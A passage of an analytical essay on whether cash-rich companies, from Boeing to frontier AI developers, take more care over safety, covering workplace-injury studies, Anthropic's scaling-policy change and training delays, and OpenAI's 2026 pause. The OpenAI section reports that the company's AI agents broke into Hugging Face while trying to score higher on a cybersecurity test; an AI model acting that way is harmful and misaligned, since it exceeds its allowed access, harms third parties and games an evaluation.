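A company can neglect safety even when it isn't short of money. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied companies that exactly met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts. These companies are more likely than others to have cut spending or rushed production to reach the forecast. The sample had more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

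OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured or became ill at companies that only just met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. In a company with 10,000 workers, that difference would mean about 46 more injured or ill workers a year. The comparison group included companies that missed their forecasts, many of which were presumably in worse financial shape. As with Madsen's airlines, trying to reach a target seems to have harmed safety more than missing it did.

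Caskey and Ozel found two likely causes. Injuries were higher where these companies had cut optional spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each employee had produced more. Hurried workers skip precautions, and those on long shifts get tired.

The effect was weaker where injuries cost the company more, according to Caskey and Ozel in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). This was the case in industries where unions negotiated over safety, in states that made companies pay more to injured workers, and at companies that depended on government contracts they could lose over a poor safety record. Managers in these situations had a reason to keep considering injuries when earnings were close to the forecast.

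Lenders can have a similar effect to analysts. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power over how it spends money, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links the cost cutting that follows to more injuries. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, and managers at those companies were more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. Analysts' questions about how managers meet their targets may improve safety, even though the targets themselves may harm it.

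These findings suggest that listing on the stock market could partly cancel the benefit of having plenty of cash. Anthropic can easily pay for safety research, but since November 2026 it has also had public shareholders who will compare its profits with forecasts every quarter.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

More competition doesn't always make an industry more dangerous. The United States stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978, and critics expected airlines to save money on maintenance as they competed on price. Rose's survey found that accident rates kept falling about as fast as before. Among the established airlines, accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71% relative to the number of flights. But airlines still had to meet federal safety standards.

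Boeing had to meet federal standards too, and two of its 737 MAX planes still crashed. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering a new design, but the following month it decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, which would be cheaper and take years less.

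The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some steep maneuvers. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The pilots couldn't regain control, and 346 people died.

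In its final report, published in September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed competition with Airbus for much of what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. The committee found that Boeing had tried hard to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing production. It also reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required MAX pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest first ordered 150 aircraft, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing $150 million on that contract. It would also have made the MAX less attractive to every other airline that already flew 737s.

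This gave Boeing a reason to play down how much the new software mattered. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities had reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

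Boeing wasn't short of money for most of this period. Its annual reports show that it spent about $41 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2018, roughly twice what it spent on research and development, and paid another $16 billion in dividends. Estimates from 2011 put the cost of developing a new aircraft at $10 billion to $12 billion, less than two years of buybacks at the 2018 rate.

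The timing of Boeing's share buybacks only partly supports the common criticism that they took money away from safety. Boeing bought back no shares in 2011 or 2012, when it chose to update the 737 and designed the first version of MCAS. It was also still paying for the 787, which was years late and far over budget. The criticism fits 2016 better, when Boeing bought back $7 billion of shares, made MCAS much more powerful and left it relying on a single sensor. Even then, using the second sensor would have cost very little compared with the buybacks. Boeing mainly wanted to avoid extra training and delay, which would have helped Airbus.

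Boeing's case shows that a profitable company can neglect safety when a rival threatens its most important product, even if the precautions are cheap. One case can't show how often this happens. Airbus was also profitable and in the same contest, and its new A320 had no comparable disasters. People study Boeing because its aircraft crashed, so the case is no evidence about profitable companies that took more care and avoided an accident. The crashes also had causes outside Boeing. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and gaps in the airline's maintenance records.

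Boeing's later record also makes it hard to blame its safety problems on wealth, because it still had serious ones when it no longer had plenty of cash. The company stopped its buybacks in 2019 and lost money in each of the next five years. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers.

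### How much of this applies to AI?

The studies are most relevant to a developer that is running out of money. That description fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Such a company has a reason to cut work that brings in no revenue this year, such as research on risks from future models. If the pattern found in factories also holds for AI developers, a surplus would make such cuts less likely.

Anthropic may be less protected than you would expect from its cash balance. In Cohn and Wardlaw's study, debt predicted injuries better than cash did, and Anthropic's compute contracts work much like debt. The payments needn't affect its safety work while its revenue grows, but if growth stopped, research would be easier to cut than those contracts.

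Even if more money does make companies safer, the benefit might be small. The largest effect Cohn and Wardlaw estimated in their three tests was about 12%, for a very large change in cash flow. An effect of that size would reduce a 10% risk of catastrophe to just under 9%.

The benefit also may not extend to catastrophes. Around 4% of the workers in Cohn and Wardlaw's data had an injury each year, so a manager who cut safety spending would soon see the effect on injuries. Injuries also cost the company money, about $99,000 each by Cohn and Wardlaw's rough estimate. An AI developer gets similar feedback about frequent faults, such as a model that deletes customers' files. It may get none about a catastrophe until one happens, and most of the victims would be people who never bought its product.

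Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that it matters a great deal whether a company has to pay for the harm it causes. Financial pressure harmed safety less where unions, compensation rules or government customers made injuries expensive. But if someone used an AI model to help build a biological weapon, it might be hard to prove which developer's model had helped, and the damage could exceed what any developer could pay.

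It is hard to tell from comparing AI developers whether the richer ones take more care over safety. Golbe couldn't find a clear answer in data on 11 airlines, which had many accidents, and there are fewer than 11 frontier developers. Researchers could compare how much developers spend on safety or how long they test each model, but those measure effort rather than whether the models are safe.

The biggest gap in the evidence is about the effect of competition. Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces within the same industry and year, which removes any effect of competition on the whole industry. Their results therefore show what happens when one company gets more money, but not when competition eases for everyone. Airline deregulation is a closer test of competition, but its reassuring result depended on safety rules that applied to every airline.

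Having more money helps a developer take precautions that are expensive, but it helps less with precautions that take time. If Ferrow needs $500 million for extra testing staff, it can pay them from its surplus. If the tests would delay its next model by three months, the surplus can replace the lost sales, but a rival still has three months to win over Ferrow's customers. Boeing could have paid for simulator training many times over and still been unwilling to accept the delay and the lost orders.

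## Have well-funded AI developers raced less?

Google and Meta have had more money than any other frontier developers, and both have spent faster since ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause in February 2026, while it still depended on investors, and delayed its next model in November, after becoming able to fund itself. But OpenAI had already paused training in the summer while losing billions of dollars a quarter, so it is unclear whether having its own money made Anthropic more willing to delay.

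### What would count as racing less?

A developer that races less might increase its spending on compute more slowly, release models less often, or hold back a model it could sell. It might also keep a costly safety commitment that its rivals haven't made.

All of these can mislead. Spending may slow because a data center is late. In 2025 Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, reportedly because of disappointing results rather than caution. A developer can also keep a model from customers while its own researchers use it to build the next one, which may speed up the race. A safety commitment is harder to misread, but outsiders learn little from it until the company has to give something up to keep it.

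### Google and Meta

Google held back for a while. It showed its conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not give most of the public access to it. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

Google's advertising profits didn't keep it cautious once it had a rival. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out. Promotional material for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that one employee who tested Bard before launch had called it "a pathological liar".

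Since February 2025, Google DeepMind has also said in its safety framework that its adoption of the framework's safety measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The same month, Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and mentioned global competition for leadership in AI in its announcement.

Spending on equipment shows how little the two companies have slowed:

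| Year | Alphabet | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $31.5 billion | $32.0 billion |
| 2023 | $32.3 billion | $28.1 billion |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | $39.2 billion |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | $72.2 billion |
| 2026, as planned early in the year | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion |

Not all of this spending pays for frontier models, since Alphabet rents out much of its computing capacity and Meta uses a lot of its own to choose posts and advertisements. But the 2026 plans were large enough to threaten the companies' ability to fund themselves. Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion of cash in 2025, less than it planned to spend on equipment in 2026. Meta's generated about $116 billion, close to the low end of its planned spending range for 2026.

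Both companies had enough cash to avoid investors altogether, but they chose to spend more than that and raised outside money. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and arranged another $27 billion through a joint venture for a data center in Louisiana. Alphabet borrowed about $32 billion within a few days in February 2026, partly through a 100-year bond. In June it announced that it would raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure.

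Their leaders have explained why. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. Few companies could survive a mistake of that size. Meta's wealth makes overspending less dangerous but doesn't reduce the danger of falling behind, so it gives Zuckerberg more reason to race.

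Meta's investors have sometimes objected:

| Date | Meta's plan for equipment spending | Share price the next day | What Meta did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | $34–39 billion in 2023 | Down 25% | Cut 11,000 jobs and spent $28.1 billion |
| April 2024 | Raised to $35–40 billion for 2024 | Down 11% | Spent $39.2 billion |
| October 2025 | $70–72 billion in 2025 and much faster growth in 2026 | Down 11% | Spent $72.2 billion and planned $115–135 billion for 2026 |
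| January 2026 | $115–135 billion in 2026 | Up 10% | |

Zuckerberg gave way to investors in 2022, although his voting control meant that nobody could force him to. Meta's revenue was falling at the time, and investors were angry about its losses on virtual reality. After its advertising business recovered, Meta ignored two similar falls in its share price. Its financial strength protected it from investors, and it used that protection to spend more on AI.

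DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, began with no outside investors and no large business to protect. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. He said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the problem and that the difficulty was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

In its first two years, DeepSeek used this freedom to work quickly and cheaply. It released its V2 model in May 2024 at such a low price that much larger Chinese companies cut theirs. V3 followed in December, and R1, which made the company famous abroad, came out less than four weeks later. DeepSeek let anyone download all three. A company under pressure from investors might have charged more or kept its methods secret, but it is unlikely to have released models faster. DeepSeek's next major model was delayed in 2025, which the Financial Times attributed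 to trouble training it on Huawei's chips.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had to pause development if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level of capability without the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24, dropped that commitment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on risk. It turned some of the most demanding measures, such as a high standard of protection against model theft, into recommendations for the whole industry.

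Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. They gave the same reason even though only Hassabis had Google's profits to draw on.

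According to the newsletter Memorandum, the new policy calls for a pause only if Anthropic leads the frontier and the risk of catastrophe is material. This makes some sense if you think a company that is behind can't affect the pace of the race. It also means Anthropic could keep training a dangerous model because a rival had a better one.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz examined whether Anthropic had broken its promises. He also reported that Holden Karnofsky argued for the policy change and thought making such specific commitments had been a mistake. Karnofsky's argument would apply whether or not the company was short of money.

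Investors may still have influenced the decision. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, and a promise to stop work would have worried some investors. If they were the main reason, Anthropic could have restored the promise after it became profitable. By July, it had raised another $65 billion and had its first quarter with an operating profit, but its revised policy from that month, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

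### What Anthropic held back

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it to the public because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. In June, the company suggested a worldwide pause in building the most powerful systems and warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the call came days after Anthropic filed for its share sale, and that sceptics saw such announcements as a business strategy.

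Employees across the industry then took up the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 people at the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so support for the idea didn't depend on an employer's finances.

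In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into a three-step plan. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but Amodei wrote that the other two required coordination.

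In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would take only the first step on its own. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The prospectus did warn investors strongly about the dangers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

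Mowshowitz read the September plan correctly but was too pessimistic about what Anthropic would do. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several steps that didn't depend on competitors. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better models.

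Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. That delay may matter more than the delays to public releases, because a company can use a model to speed up AI research without releasing it.

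More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described this problem to Axios a week earlier. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Staff with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

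An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The sources were anonymous, and alarmed people may be more likely to talk to reporters. Still, Mills found similar fears at a company with a surplus and at one with large losses.

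### How much did the delay cost?

Anthropic could easily afford the six-week delay. If its revenue grew by 23% a quarter, half its recent rate, and the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, its revenue over the following year would be about 9% lower, a loss of roughly $11 billion out of $118 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because much of the growth would come from models Anthropic already sells, although it leaves out customers who would switch to a rival for good. After its listing, Anthropic had about $250 billion, more than twenty times the estimated loss.

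The six-week delay is a much larger loss in time than in money. Amodei wrote that American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead, or put Anthropic six weeks behind if it was level with its rivals.

The 14-day wait costs less than it might seem to, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research g times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days sets the work back by W × (1 − 1/g) days:

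| Length of the wait | New model makes research 20% faster | New model makes research twice as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That figure compares AI assistance with none, so a single new model probably adds much less. For now, the 14-day wait may slow Anthropic by only two or three days per model. The wait would matter more if models began to improve one another quickly, which is the situation Amodei wants it for.

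In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, finds the offer hopelessly small. He assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic is six model generations away from a critical level of capability. The six waits would total 84 days, but by the formula above they would delay the work by 14 to 42 days.

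Anthropic can also drop any of these measures, which Amodei calls experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). They therefore bind the company less than the promise it gave up in February, but Anthropic has carried out the delay, while it never had to act on the promise.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when trading opened that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have caused part of the rise. The shares had also fallen below their $83 listing price the week before, so some recovery wouldn't have been surprising. But if shareholders had been desperate for the next model, news of a delay should have pushed the price down.

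### OpenAI paused first

OpenAI, which had much less money than Anthropic, slowed down three months before Anthropic announced its delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

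OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave a second reason for concern. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety.

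By September 11, less than four weeks later, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public over a similar concern, so the comparison somewhat supports the idea that a company with money can wait longer. However, Anthropic was not yet clearly profitable when it decided this in April, and the two companies may have judged their models' dangers or safeguards differently.

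| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter of 2026 | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Training | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks in November | Paused frontier training in the summer |
| Reason given | More time for security and alignment, with no incident behind the delay | A break-in by its own agents and signs of dangerous hacking ability |
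| Releases | Withheld Mythos in April and paused new frontier releases by November | Launched Astra by September 11, then adopted rules that could slow later releases |
| Slowing down alone | Warned in June that rivals would race ahead | Argued by December that a developer holding back alone can lose ground |

A pause costs a company like OpenAI more than it costs Anthropic. At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI loses about $5 billion every six weeks, and delaying a model postpones the revenue that would reduce those losses, but OpenAI still paused. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the decision as putting it at a disadvantage to competitors. The company now wants developers to agree on limits on how capable their models may become before they have adequate safeguards.

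Google DeepMind, which has more money behind it than either company, seems to have been moving in the opposite direction. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to AI's ability to improve itself.

### Was it the money?

The best evidence that money made some restraint possible is Anthropic's November delay. According to Amodei, neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one caused it. OpenAI, by contrast, paused after its agents had attacked another company, when continuing might have looked reckless even to its investors. A company can more easily justify taking precautions without an emergency if it can pay for them and its leaders don't have to ask for more money the following month.

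The timing also fits, since Anthropic gave up its promise while it depended on investors and began to hold back models as its finances improved. But several other things changed in the same months, and the most important was probably the technology. In September, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because he thought a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He urged all developers to act as if the incident had happened to them, and he didn't mention being able to afford a slowdown.

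Staff may have pushed Anthropic in the same direction. Nolan's report on the delay describes prominent safety researchers breaking with the company and more than 100 protesters outside its offices on the day of its listing. Amodei wrote in his November essay that many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. If he is right that this makes rivals copy those practices, competition for researchers can encourage caution at loss-making developers as well as profitable ones.

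Politics also gave developers a reason to appear careful. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Amodei proposed a law in the same essay that revealed the delay. A company that has already adopted a short waiting period is better placed to argue for one, and it can show that it survived the wait.

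A slowdown for everyone might also suit a company that is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this point about Anthropic in September, when it was profitable, preparing to go public and, in Karpf's view, winning the race. Such a motive better explains a call for common limits than a delay that applied only to Anthropic. Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were not in that position, also responded favorably to the proposal, as Karpf acknowledges.

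Compute shortages could have made the delays cheaper. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra was using up its capacity. Anthropic was renting expensive chips at short notice in the same quarter. Chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers, so postponing a training run may bring in revenue in the short term. Neither company has given this as a reason for the delays, and it wouldn't explain why Anthropic moved so many of its researchers to other work.

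The evidence against the money explanation is broader. Google and Meta raced harder as they grew richer, and OpenAI paused without a surplus. Anthropic's conduct also suggests that money wasn't its constraint. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, yet Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. Competition is a more likely reason than money for the difference of 46 to 76 days, since a law would make Anthropic's American rivals wait as well. The Straits Times mentions pressure from investors as well as the race to keep up, but the founders control the votes, the company had about $250 billion, and the share price rose on news of a longer delay.
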